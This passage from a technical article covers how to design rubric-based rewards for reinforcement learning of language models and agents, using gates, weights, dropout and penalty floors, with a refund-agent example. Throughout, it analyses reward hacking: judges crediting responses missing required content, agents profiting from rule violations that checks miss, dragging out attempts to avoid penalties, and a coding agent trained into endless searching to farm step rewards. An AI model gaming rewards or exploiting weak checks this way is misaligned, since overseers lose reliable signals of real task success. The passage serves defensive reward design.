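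| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| GRPO with a fixed original rubric | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Rubric adapted during training | 13.0 | 26.4 |

The final rubric did worse than the original, though each result comes from a single run and the two rubrics differ in wording as well as weights. A plausible reason is that the final rubric's emphasis suited the errors of a nearly trained model, while a new model still had to learn what that model had already mastered. If so, the weights at the end of an adaptive run are a poor choice for the next one.

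Changing a criterion's weight also can't fix errors in how the judge scores it. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the information or action that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. Raising the weight of such a criterion increases the reward for responses that don't meet it. In their method, the judge therefore gives three scores (whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it), and the lowest is used. Removing these evidence checks, along with a related cap on the whole response, lowered scores by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 on MMOral-OPG.

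### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets a random part of each rubric's weights to zero at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. All attempts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. This is meant to stop the model from relying on a trick that satisfies the same criterion at every step, such as opening every answer with a tidy list to pass "well organised".

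Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this leaves each criterion's average influence in the same proportion as before. It mainly adds noise. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the score of attempt $i$ on criterion $k$ minus the group's mean. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance of the attempt's lead over the group is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2.$$

Two attempts can both be 0.5 ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other because it leads by 0.1 on each of five criteria. If half of the criteria are randomly dropped, the standard deviation of the first lead is 0.25 and that of the second is 0.11. A broad improvement therefore gives a steadier signal than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

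They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to a separate set of questions. They also tested POW3R, which works in the opposite direction by giving more weight to criteria on which the attempts in a group differ most, because those criteria give the most information about which attempt is better. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions were as follows.

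| Weights during training | Best held-out score | Mean, steps 400–600 | Criteria that only the training judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, fixed | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| POW3R | 31.0% | 27.0% | 42.2% |

All four runs reached about the same best score, so the choice of weights mainly affected how far the score fell afterwards. POW3R ended below the run with no intervention and scored lower at every checkpoint that Yang, Guo and colleagues compared. They suggest that POW3R puts the most pressure on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. This was one test, with POW3R's published settings, on questions unlike those used in training. POW3R's inventors may not have claimed an advantage on such questions. But three of the researchers also worked on POW3R, which makes a careless test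 of it less likely.

The gain from dropout was larger on scientific questions, where the mean rose from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent with half of the criteria dropped. But the smallest model gained nothing on medical questions at that rate, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.5 points lower with 60 per cent of the criteria dropped than with the fixed rubric.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective, since one copy can keep rewarding a trick after another is dropped. If three criteria express the same requirement, independent dropout at 50 per cent removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time. In the experiments, dropping similar criteria as a block gave higher held-out scores than independent dropout at every model size and in both subjects.

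POW3R and *CompoWorld* both raise the weight of some criteria according to the group's results, but only one of them appeared to help. They differ in which criteria they favour and in who does the scoring. CompoWorld's criteria are code checks on the final state of the services and on recorded outputs, so an agent can't pass a check for a sent email just by writing a well-phrased message. A judge's verdict is easier to influence. Until someone compares the two methods on the same tasks, it seems safer to raise weights during training only for criteria with reliable checks.

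Dropout has its own danger for a short rubric like the refund agent's. If a step leaves out the outcome dimension, the four attempts, with the gates still in place, get these advantages:

| Trajectory | Full rubric | Without outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clumsy | +1.36 | +0.20 |
| B: polished, wrong outcome | +0.21 | +1.00 |
| C: correct, no identity check | −1.44 | −1.66 |
| D: immediate hand-off | −0.12 | +0.46 |

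For that step, the update favours both a wrong refund and the hand-off over a correct refund. The method suits rubrics with many criteria of similar importance. In the refund rubric, the designer could drop individual message criteria but should always keep the gates and the outcome.

### Estimating sensitivity before retraining

Retraining for every candidate set of weights takes a lot of compute, but rescoring logged attempts takes little. For each group, the designer can compute the advantages under the old and new weights and check their correlation. If the shop raises the message weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and shrinks the others in proportion, the correlation for the four refund attempts with gates is 0.99 and their order stays the same. The polished but wrong refund B would overtake the correct refund A only at a message weight above 0.53, so choosing an exact value between 0.2 and 0.3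 is not worth much effort.

Gates make the reward less sensitive to the weights, because an attempt that fails one, such as C, gets zero whatever the weights are.

Logged attempts show only the trade-offs that the agent has already tried. If no attempt contains the six extra lookups for a hidden refund, the designer cannot use the log to find the break-even point at an economy weight of 0.083. The designer should therefore write a few of the missing attempts by hand, especially careful but slow ones, and find the weight at which each stops being worthwhile.

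The effect of changing the outcome weight also changes as the agent improves. While correct refunds are rare, many groups of attempts contain none, and the outcome weight has no effect in those groups. Once half of the refunds are correct, almost every group contains both correct and incorrect refunds, so the same change of weight affects nearly all of them. An estimate from the first days of training therefore needs to be repeated on later attempts.

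## Deciding which failures to gate and how to write the gate

After setting the weights, the designer has to decide which failures to gate instead of counting them in the weighted sum. If there are too few gates, an agent can still increase its reward through some violations, but if there are too many, most attempts score zero and the training algorithm has little to compare.

### A test for each gate

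A failure should have a gate only if no amount of good work elsewhere should make up for it, a check can detect it reliably, and the agent can avoid it.

To apply the first condition, the designer can compare an attempt that is perfect except for this one fault with an attempt that achieved nothing but broke no rule. The identity check meets this condition because the shop would rather have no refund than a perfect one that began with opening a stranger's account. Courtesy belongs in the weighted sum, since a correct refund with a rude message is still better for the shop than no refund. Rubrics often name failures that meet the condition without gating them. For example, Gunjal and colleagues use the label Essential for criteria whose "omission invalidates the response".

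A gate that misses a violation lets the attempt keep its full reward, and a false alarm takes the reward away from a good attempt. Small error rates add up across gates, so if each of ten independent gates wrongly fails 5 per cent of faultless attempts, only 60 per cent of those attempts keep their reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which trains models to answer questions about images, the trained grader scored 95.0 per cent of criteria correctly. But each response had about three criteria, and the grader got all of them right in only 87.3 per cent of responses. If there is a trustworthy reference answer, the rubric writer must also confirm that it passes every essential criterion. Any criterion it fails is wrong or unnecessary. The shop could similarly run its gates on past refunds that its staff handled correctly.

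The third condition rules out gates that depend on luck. Suppose a gate requires the customer to accept the decision, but 30 per cent of customers reject any decision. An attempt worth 0.85 then gets zero 30 per cent of the time. This adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.39, which is larger than the 0.35 difference between the correct refund A and the wrong refund B.

Applied to the refund agent, the test gives these results:

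| Failure | Can other quality make up for it? | Reliable check? | Avoidable? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens account without identity check | No | Yes, from the tool log | Yes | Gate |
| Exceeds refund limit without approval | No | Yes, from the tool log | Yes | Gate |
| Refunds the wrong amount | Partly, as staff can correct it | Yes | Not always | Weight |
| Tells the customer something false | No | Only with a good judge | Yes | Penalty until the judge proves reliable |
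| Customer rejects the decision | Yes | Yes | No | Leave out |

Prohibitions meet the third condition more easily than requirements do. Any agent can refrain from opening an account, but an untrained one may be unable to find the right amount, and a gate on the amount would then give nearly every attempt zero. But an agent can satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing, as in the immediate hand-off D.

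### Products of pass-or-fail checks

The simplest form multiplies the weighted sum by a 0 or 1 for each rule, as in the refund agent's reward. *CARE* (2026) uses this form against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. A judge scores a response's general quality, and the method multiplies that score by pass-or-fail scores for constraints it adds to the rubric. *CARE* cites *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) among earlier work in which such a veto was effective.

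Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use a veto to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote a rubric that includes pitfalls, which are typical hallucinations or reasoning errors. With the veto written out, the reward for content is

$$R=v\,\big(0.5\,R_{\text{ans}}+0.5\,R_{\text{rub}}\big).$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, $R_{\text{rub}}$ is the weighted fraction of positive criteria that the response meets, and $v$ is 0 if a judge confirms that the response fell into a pitfall. The instructions to Gemini describe an answer that violates an Essential criterion as "functionally useless", but these criteria carry only positive weights, so a response can miss one and keep its other credit. One confirmed hallucination, however, cancels a correct answer. This choice fits the third condition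 because a model can always avoid making a false claim but can't always find the required fact.

The veto depends on the quality of the pitfalls. The judge reads the response and the criterion but not the image, so if Gemini misread the image when it wrote the pitfall, the veto penalizes an accurate description. Training with the rubric reward gave an average benchmark score of 67.7, compared with 66.3 for a reward based only on the final answer. The two rewards differ in much more than the veto, so the comparison does not show what the veto contributed.

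When the judge gives no verdict, Tian and colleagues' code retries the call up to three times. If a call about a pitfall still fails, the veto does not apply, because a network fault or an unreadable reply is not evidence against the response. This default is reasonable if the agent cannot cause the failure, but an agent that could make the judge's reply unreadable by writing a strange message could avoid the gate. For the refund agent, it would be safer to leave an attempt out of its group if the log needed for the identity check is missing.

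### Thresholds and required order

If a check returns a score $s$ between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, a gate needs a threshold $\theta$:

$$g=\begin{cases}1,& s\ge\theta,\\0,& s<\theta.\end{cases}$$

This creates a jump in the reward. In Hugging Face's coding example, code that passes four of ten tests gets zero, while code that passes five and has perfect style gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. A small grading error near the threshold can therefore decide most of the reward. If an attempt's true score is 0.55, the threshold is 0.5 and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attempt fails the gate about three times in ten. Such errors affect the fewest attempts when the threshold is set where few attempts score.

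Some rules concern the order of the agent's actions. *RUBAS* has a template for these rules. The rubric names one tool that the agent must call before another, and code compares the positions of the calls in the record. The refund agent's first gate has this form. The agent passes if it checks identity before first opening the account, or if it never opens the account. The rule should also cover the result of the earlier call. A check of positions alone would have passed the banking agent that filed a request and paid while the request was still pending, because it called the right tools in the right order.

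Order can also determine how much credit an attempt keeps. If the stages of a task have weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ and pass-or-fail results $g_1,\dots,g_K$, the reward

$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\prod_{j=1}^{k}g_j$$

pays for each stage only if the agent has also passed every earlier one. Suppose finding the order is worth 0.3, refunding the right amount 0.5 and explaining the refund 0.2. An agent that finds the order, refunds the wrong amount and explains it well gets 0.3, compared with 0.5 from a plain sum. This suits stages that depend on each other, but it is too mild for the identity check, because an agent that breaks the rule late keeps the credit for everything before it.

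### A gate that tolerates one partial miss

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a two-tier rule that sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion outright (a score below 0.5) or partially misses two. A single partial miss only lowers the weighted sum, so a response can still earn a reward if a judge wrongly gives it half credit on one essential criterion. The rule's tolerance depends on how finely the rubric divides the task, because splitting one essential criterion into two can turn one partial miss into two and reduce the reward to zero.

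The method applies the gate after rescaling each criterion's scores within the group, and this affects which responses pass. Suppose three responses score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on an essential criterion, with the threshold at 0.5. Because the scores lie on both sides of the threshold, the method stretches them over the whole range, to 0, 0.4 and 1. The middle response now fails, although its original score was above the threshold. If the weakest response had scored 0.5, the rescaled scores would be 0.5, 0.625 and 1, and the middle response would count as a partial success.

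Nearly perfect responses can fail as well. If all scores on two essential criteria lie between 0.95 and 0.99, a response with 0.95 on both gets 0.5 on both after rescaling, which counts as two partial misses and makes its reward zero. The problem arises only with continuous measures, such as the similarity between two texts, because rescaling leaves a judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. Failing nearly perfect responses may be acceptable when the aim is to pick the best of several good transcriptions. For a rule such as the identity check, the gate should use the original score, because whether an attempt broke the rule does not depend on the other attempts.

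With each of three sets of training data, models trained with the full method scored higher on average over 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer (77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4). The training setups also differed in their criteria, grading and rescaling, so these results don't show whether the two-tier rule is better than a plain veto or a plain sum.

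### Gating one criterion by another

A gate can also cancel a single criterion instead of the whole reward. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) study criteria that make sense only if another criterion is met. For example, credit for using evidence well should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a missing medical warning is a fault only if the response gives medical advice. A plain sum gives the full credit and applies the penalty regardless.

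Their method, GEAR, uses a graph with an arrow from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. Let $p_i$ be the judge's score for criterion $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ the share of that score that survives if condition $j$ fails. Starting from the criteria without conditions, GEAR computes an adjusted score for each:

$$q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in\text{Pa}(i)}\big(q_j+(1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of conditions for criterion $i$. The share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If every $\lambda$ is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. If every $\lambda$ is 0 and the judge only passes or fails conditions, each condition is a hard gate on the criteria that depend on it.

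For the refund agent, suppose the outcome is a strong prerequisite for the message score and a condition for any economy score. B, which paid the wrong amount, then gets 0.2 for procedure and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for its message. Its total is 0.24 instead of 0.5, while the correct refund A keeps its 0.85. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a short answer earns credit only if it is correct, which corresponds to a graph with a single arrow of this kind and $\lambda=0$. GEAR also lowers scores gradually when the outcome is uncertain. If a judge scores the outcome 0.8, the message keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84 per cent of its score.

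Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks and changed only how the reward combined the criterion scores. Each figure is an average over three benchmarks and three training runs:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates between criteria | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates on all three benchmarks, with both models. One likely reason is that there were so many gates. The medical rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria and 10.9 arrows. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the criteria, and a human audit of 180 arrows found 8.3 per cent invalid. Each misjudged criterion or invalid arrow can delete credit that the response had earned. On 300 human-labelled cases, hard gates preserved 23 per cent of the credit that should have survived, while GEAR preserved 65 per cent.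 GEAR still cut undeserved credit from 0.082 per case with the plain sum to 0.010.

Clearer criteria alone achieved about half of GEAR's improvement. Writing each condition into the criterion that depends on it, and using a plain sum, raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A shop could do the same just by rewording "the message explains the refund clearly" as "the message clearly explains a correct refund".

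These results are evidence against having a fallible judge decide many hard gates. They provide little evidence about using two gates that are checked against a tool log, and none of the tasks involved agents. GEAR also cannot express alternatives. For example, a shop may accept either a correct refund or a justified hand-off, but an arrow from the refund to the message would reduce the message credit of every hand-off, including the justified ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a stricter related approach that gives credit for a dimension only if all of its criteria are met.

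### Where the gate stands in the calculation

Whether a gate is hard depends on its position in the formula. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a `Gate` that requires code to compile is a component of a `WeightedSum`, next to the tests and the style score:

```python
composite = WeightedSum(
    [Gate(CompilesRubric(), 1.0), TestsPassRubric(), StyleRubric()],
    [0.2, 0.5, 0.3],
)
```

The gate returns zero if the code does not compile, but the sum multiplies that zero by 0.2. The failure therefore costs at most 0.2, and the style score can still add up to 0.3. (The example's purpose is to show how to log separate scores.)

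If the refund agent's designer made the same mistake and replaced the procedure dimension with an identity gate of weight 0.2, C would get 0.8 despite its unauthorised access. That is less than A's 0.85 but far more than B's 0.5 or D's 0.4. C's advantage would be +0.85, so the update would still make skipping the check more likely.

*RUBAS* deliberately limits the effect of some rules in this way. If an attempt violates a criterion marked as non-negotiable, the corresponding dimension receives a penalty score, but the other dimensions keep their scores. Suppose tool use receives a penalty score of −1, the bottom of the scale, and all other active dimensions get +1. The total is then 0 with the weights for harmful tasks, but 0.78 with the weights for ordinary requests, because tool use makes up only a ninth of the total weight there. An attempt can therefore violate a non-negotiable criterion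 and still get a high total if the criterion's dimension has a small weight.

The code also has to apply the gate to the reward before the algorithm compares the attempts in the group. If it multiplied each attempt's advantage by the gate's result, C would get an advantage of 0 instead of −1.44. The update would then not penalize the violation, so the policy would not learn to avoid it.

### Gates, penalties and repeated violations

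A penalty subtracts a fixed amount $P$ from the weighted sum. If the sum lies between 0 and 1, a penalty above 1 ranks every violation below every compliant attempt, as a gate should. With a smaller penalty, good work elsewhere can make up for a violation. For example, with $P=0.3$, C gets 0.6 and still outscores the wrong refund and the hand-off. A smaller penalty suits faults that vary in degree, such as a late reply, where the designer can say how much good work makes up for them.

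A gate and a penalty also differ when every attempt in a group breaks the rule. A gate gives all the attempts the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the group. A penalty lowers all the rewards equally, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The advantages are then the same as if the rule did not exist, and the update favours the attempt that scores highest on the other criteria.

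A gate, for its part, makes further violations free. Once the refund agent has opened an account without an identity check, its reward is zero. Issuing a refund above the limit can't lower it, and neither can a false message. Subtracting a penalty for each violation has the same weakness if the code then replaces negative totals with zero, as Bank-World's does. One solution is a floor that falls with the number of violations $n$:

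$$R=\begin{cases}\sum_d w_d s_d,& n=0,\\-\kappa n,& n\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

With $\kappa=0.5$, the first violation brings the reward to −0.5 and the second to −1. $n$ should count individual acts, because if it counts broken rules, a hundred unauthorised payments are penalised the same as one. Varying the penalty can also give the agent a reason to report a mistake. For example, the floor could be −0.5 if the agent tells a supervisor that it opened the wrong account and −1 if it doesn't. Both are worse than any compliant attempt, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the rule and then confessing.

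### How low the floor has to be

A floor of zero is enough if the check finds every violation. If it misses some, breaking the rule may be worth the risk. Suppose compliance earns $R_c$, an undetected violation earns $R_v$, and a detected one earns $-f$. If the check catches violations with probability $q$, breaking the rule earns $(1-q)R_v-qf$ on average. This exceeds $R_c$ when

$$q<\frac{R_v-R_c}{R_v+f}.$$

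If a supervisor rarely approves refunds above the limit, waiting for approval might earn the agent 0.1 on average, while paying without approval earns 0.9 if undetected. With a floor of zero for caught violations, paying without approval has the higher expected reward unless the check catches at least 89 per cent of cases. With a floor of −1, catching 42 per cent is enough.

| Reward for compliance | Floor 0 | Floor −0.5 | Floor −1 | Floor −3 |
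|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 57% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 36% | 26% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 7% | 5% | 3% |

The second row is the immediate hand-off, which earns 0.4. A hand-off is a poor result on an ordinary case, but it gives the agent a compliant way to end a case it can't resolve. If the designer removed all credit for hand-offs, deterring violations in such cases would require a higher detection rate.

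Judges can easily fall short of these rates. In an audit for *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the grader wrongly gave credit in 18.0 per cent of cases where the response was designed to mislead it. A gate that caught the other 82 per cent would deter the unapproved refund with a floor of −1, but not with a floor of zero. Fan and Yoon's smaller judge still gave credit in 82 per cent of cases after they had deleted the required content. A gate that caught only the other 18 per cent would need a floor below about −3.5 to deter the refund.

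Such a low floor has costs of its own, because it increases the group's standard deviation and compresses the differences between compliant attempts. For the four refund attempts, the advantages are:

| Trajectory | Floor 0 | Floor −1 | Floor −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clumsy | +1.36 | +0.94 | +0.64 |
| B: polished, wrong outcome | +0.21 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| C: correct, no identity check | −1.44 | −1.68 | −1.73 |
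| D: immediate hand-off | −0.12 | +0.30 | +0.54 |

With a floor of −10, the update pushes the policy towards a wrong refund almost as strongly as towards a correct one. C's advantage hardly changes, because no attempt in a group of four can have an advantage below −1.73.

A low floor also increases the penalty for false alarms. If the gate wrongly fails 5 per cent of correct refunds like A, their average reward is 0.81 with a floor of zero and 0.76 with a floor of −1. With a floor of −10 it is 0.31, so an agent would get more reward by handing over every case, which never triggers the gate. Improving the check is therefore better than lowering the floor. If code can determine from the log whether the failure occurred, $q$ is close to 1 and a floor of zero or slightly below is enough.

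### A floor above the worst result

The floor also has to fit the range of the other rewards. In *RUBAS*, rubric scores run from −1 to 1, and an attempt that never reaches its end, usually because it hits the limit on text length, gets −0.5. A finished attempt scores lower than an unfinished one if it meets less than a quarter of its criteria by weight. The reward also subtracts 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning, so a finished attempt without reasoning has to meet more than 55 per cent of its criteria by weight to score higher than an unfinished one.

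An agent that is about to score badly can therefore gain by not finishing. Suppose that on a harmful task it has already called a forbidden tool and is about to give an unsafe answer, but its tool arguments are acceptable. If the two failed dimensions score −1 and the other scores +1, finishing earns −0.83, while writing until the limit earns −0.5. Refusing at that point would earn 0, so training encourages writing until the limit only if the agent rarely tries refusing.

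*RUBAS* tested a rival reward with a simpler form of the same loophole. An external safety model gives each finished attempt +1 or −1, and an unfinished attempt gets −0.5. On GLM-4.7-Flash, all three training runs with this reward collapsed into repetitive text or a failure to call tools. The −0.5 floor may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. A rule-based reward that gave unfinished attempts 0, its lowest value, also collapsed on this model, while the *RUBAS* reward, which has a floor of −0.5 too, did not.

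An unfinished attempt may deserve a higher reward than a harmful one, since an agent that ran out of space may have done no damage. But it is a mistake to give every unfinished attempt −0.5 regardless of what the agent did before the cut-off. The refund agent's code should first apply its gates to the unfinished record, then give the milder floor of −0.5 only if the agent broke no rule.

### Learning the penalty from a permitted rate

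Sometimes the designer knows how often a fault is acceptable but not what it should cost. Suppose the shop tolerates needless hand-offs in at most 5 per cent of cases. This is a constrained optimisation problem: maximise the average weighted score while the average of $c$, which is 1 for a needless hand-off and 0 otherwise, stays at or below a limit $\ell$. The usual solution trains the policy on

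$$R(\tau)=S(\tau)-\lambda\,c(\tau)$$

and adjusts the price $\lambda$ after each round by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat c-\ell)\big),$$

where $\hat c$ is the observed rate and $\eta$ the size of the adjustment. With $\eta=0.5$ and needless hand-offs in 25 per cent of attempts, the price rises by 0.1 per round. It falls again once the rate is below 5 per cent. The price therefore follows the policy as it improves, whereas a fixed penalty has to be right from the start.

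This works well for budgets, waiting times and other faults where only the average matters. It doesn't suit the identity check, because a limit of 1 per cent lets the agent open one account in a hundred without verification. A limit of zero doesn't solve this, because the penalty could then only rise, and a very high penalty compresses all other differences just as a floor of −10 does. The method also counts only the faults that the judge finds. If the judge misses half of the needless hand-offs, a measured rate of 5 per cent means a true rate of 10 per cent.

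### Ranking by priority

Lexicographic ordering compares attempts on the most important quality first and uses the next one only to break ties. A gate with a floor below every compliant score is a simple two-level case. It ranks attempts first by whether they broke a rule, then ranks the compliant ones by their weighted sum. A full ordering would also rank the violating attempts against each other.

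GRPO needs numeric rewards, which the designer can get by ranking the attempts in a group. Ranking the refund agent's attempts by gates first, then outcome, then the remaining dimensions gives the order A, B, D, C. Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 then give advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This method needs no weights between the levels and avoids the tiny numbers that strict priorities require in a weighted sum. But ranks discard the size of each difference, so a trivially better message can count as much as a correct refund.

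Ranking qualities by priority works only if attempts often tie on the higher-priority ones. If the first quality is a continuous score, two attempts almost never tie, so the later qualities have almost no effect. The designer then has to divide the score into a few levels, which means setting thresholds, as with a gate. Ranking by priority is therefore most useful when there are several pass-or-fail rules that clearly differ in importance.

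### Transforming scores before adding them

A softer method makes low scores count for more without cancelling the reward. The designer takes the logarithm of each score before adding:

$$\sum_d w_d\log s_d=\log\prod_d s_d^{\,w_d}.$$

Adding the weighted logarithms of the scores ranks attempts by a weighted product, which favours balanced scores, as multiplying thoroughness by speed did. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 times its weight to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12 times its weight. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the scores need a lower limit such as 0.05.

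With that limit, the weighted products for the four refund attempts are 0.81 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.87 for C and 0.19 for D. B, the wrong refund, falls from 0.5 in the plain sum to 0.22. C still comes first, because skipping the identity check only halves its procedure score. Even if the check were a separate dimension with a weight of 0.1, failing it would only multiply the total by 0.05^0.1, or about 0.74.

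The lower limit determines how much a complete failure reduces the score. Reducing the limit from 0.05 to 0.001 lowers that factor from 0.74 to 0.50, but also makes the judge's errors near zero affect the score far more. The transformation therefore suits qualities that should all reach a decent level, such as accuracy and clarity in the message to the customer. The refund agent can use it for its message criteria and keep the identity and approval rules as gates on the whole sum.

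## Keeping a gated reward learnable over many steps

The refund agent needs few steps and can break only two rules. An agent that works for a hundred steps has many more chances to break a rule, and a single violation brings its reward to zero even if the other 99 steps were good. If most attempts end this way, the training algorithm has few differences in reward to learn from.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

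Suppose each of the $G$ attempts in a group passes all gates with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that none passes is $(1-p)^G$. The policy learns nothing from such a group because every attempt receives the same reward of zero. With eight attempts, this happens in 66 per cent of groups when $p=0.05$ and 17 per cent when $p=0.2$.

Long tasks easily make $p$ this low. An agent that breaks a rule at one risky step in ten passes all gates 59 per cent of the time if the task has five risky steps, but only 5 per cent of the time if it has 28.

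| Chance of passing all gates | No attempt passes | Exactly one passes | Two or more pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 34% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3% | 96% |

If one attempt out of eight passes and the rest get zero, the passing attempt's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether its reward was 0.85 or 0.4, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The rubric's weights therefore affect the update only in groups where at least two attempts pass, which is 6 per cent of groups at $p=0.05$.

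Increasing the group size from 8 to 64 attempts per task reduces the share of groups without a passing attempt from 66 to 4 per cent, but takes about eight times the computation. The formula underestimates this share when tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent never passes on half of the tasks and passes 40 per cent of the time on the other half, its average pass rate is 20 per cent. The formula then gives 17 per cent for groups of eight, but the actual share is 51 per cent.

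Researchers see the same problem in practice. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone apps, found that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common. As the policy becomes more predictable, it gets some tasks right every time and others wrong every time. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), checkpoints with a higher share of problems that the model never solved also performed worse, but this correlation doesn't show that the unsolved problems hurt training, because a weak model would produce both.

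### False alarms over many checks

Ten gates that each wrongly fire on only 2 per cent of sound trajectories together zero the reward of 18 per cent of them. These errors become a larger share of all zeros as the agent improves. If the gates catch every real violation, false alarms cause about three in ten zeros when the agent breaks a rule in 30 per cent of its attempts, and about nine in ten when it breaks one in only 2 per cent. The penalty for a false alarm is also harshest then. In a group of eight equally good attempts, one false alarm gives the affected attempt an advantage of −2.65.

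When a check runs at every step, longer attempts face more false alarms. If the check wrongly fails 1 per cent of steps, a refund worth 0.85 that takes 80 steps earns 0.38 on average, while an immediate hand-off worth 0.4 that takes two steps earns 0.39. The agent would do slightly better to give up, even though neither course breaks a rule.

### What the zeros do to the other attempts

When a gate sets an attempt's reward to zero, the group's mean reward falls. This is why the advantage of B, the polished attempt with the wrong refund, rose from −0.75 without gates to +0.21 with them.

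The effect grows with the number of violations. Take a group of eight with one attempt like B, some that fail a gate, and the rest correct refunds like A:

| Attempts that fail a gate | Advantage of B (wrong refund) | Advantage of A (correct refund) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 2 | −0.26 | +0.71 |
| 3 | +0.03 | +0.92 |
| 5 | +0.61 | +1.56 |
| 7 | +2.65 | – |

When a group contains three or more violations, the update makes wrong refunds more likely, though it still favours correct refunds more if the group contains any. The problem goes away once violations become rare, but by then the policy may have learned to write excellent messages while refunding the wrong amount.

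It helps to give B less credit for its message and for taking few steps. Changing the gate would not solve the problem, because B obeyed the rules and should score above C. With the refund agent's version of Lv and colleagues' graph, B gets 0.24 and the hand-off D gets 0.22. The group mean is then 0.33, so both have negative advantages even with C at zero.

### Gated Reward Accumulation

When an agent rarely completes a whole task, a designer may want to add a small reward for each sensible step. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with software agents in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, then used a gate to fix the problems it caused. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to fix bugs in code repositories within 15 turns. The model first imitated about 3,000 attempts by the larger DeepSeek-V3, then trained with GRPO for up to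 100 steps.

The outcome reward had four values:

- −2 if the agent never submitted its work;
- −1 if it submitted without changing any code;
- 0 if its change failed the tests;
- 10 if its change passed.

Each turn also earned 0.1 for a correctly formatted action, 0.1 for a tool call that ran without an error, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or the submit tool (0.1 for web search).

The direct version adds these rewards together. Gated Reward Accumulation, or G-RA, ranks them by priority, with the outcome first, then the format, then the two rewards for tool use. A reward counts only if those with higher priority clear a threshold. An attempt without a submitted change therefore loses all its step rewards, and a badly formatted turn loses its rewards for tool use.

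On SWE-bench Verified, the two versions moved in opposite directions. The figures are percentages of attempts, averaged over three random seeds:

| Training steps | Direct: submitted | Direct: changed code | G-RA: submitted | G-RA: changed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 19.6 | 47.6 | 19.6 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 6.6 | 67.0 | 23.8 |
| 50 | 12.4 | 4.6 | 79.0 | 22.2 |
| 75 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 93.8 | 22.4 |
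| 100 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 80.6 | 17.2 |

The reward values explain the collapse. A turn could earn up to 0.4, so an agent that searched files for all 15 turns and never submitted could collect 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that submitted a failing change after six turns got 2.4. Only a change that passed the tests was clearly worth submitting early, and the model almost never produced one. The trained agent ran one text search after another until its turns ran out. In one example, it kept searching for the faulty code even though the task description gave its location.

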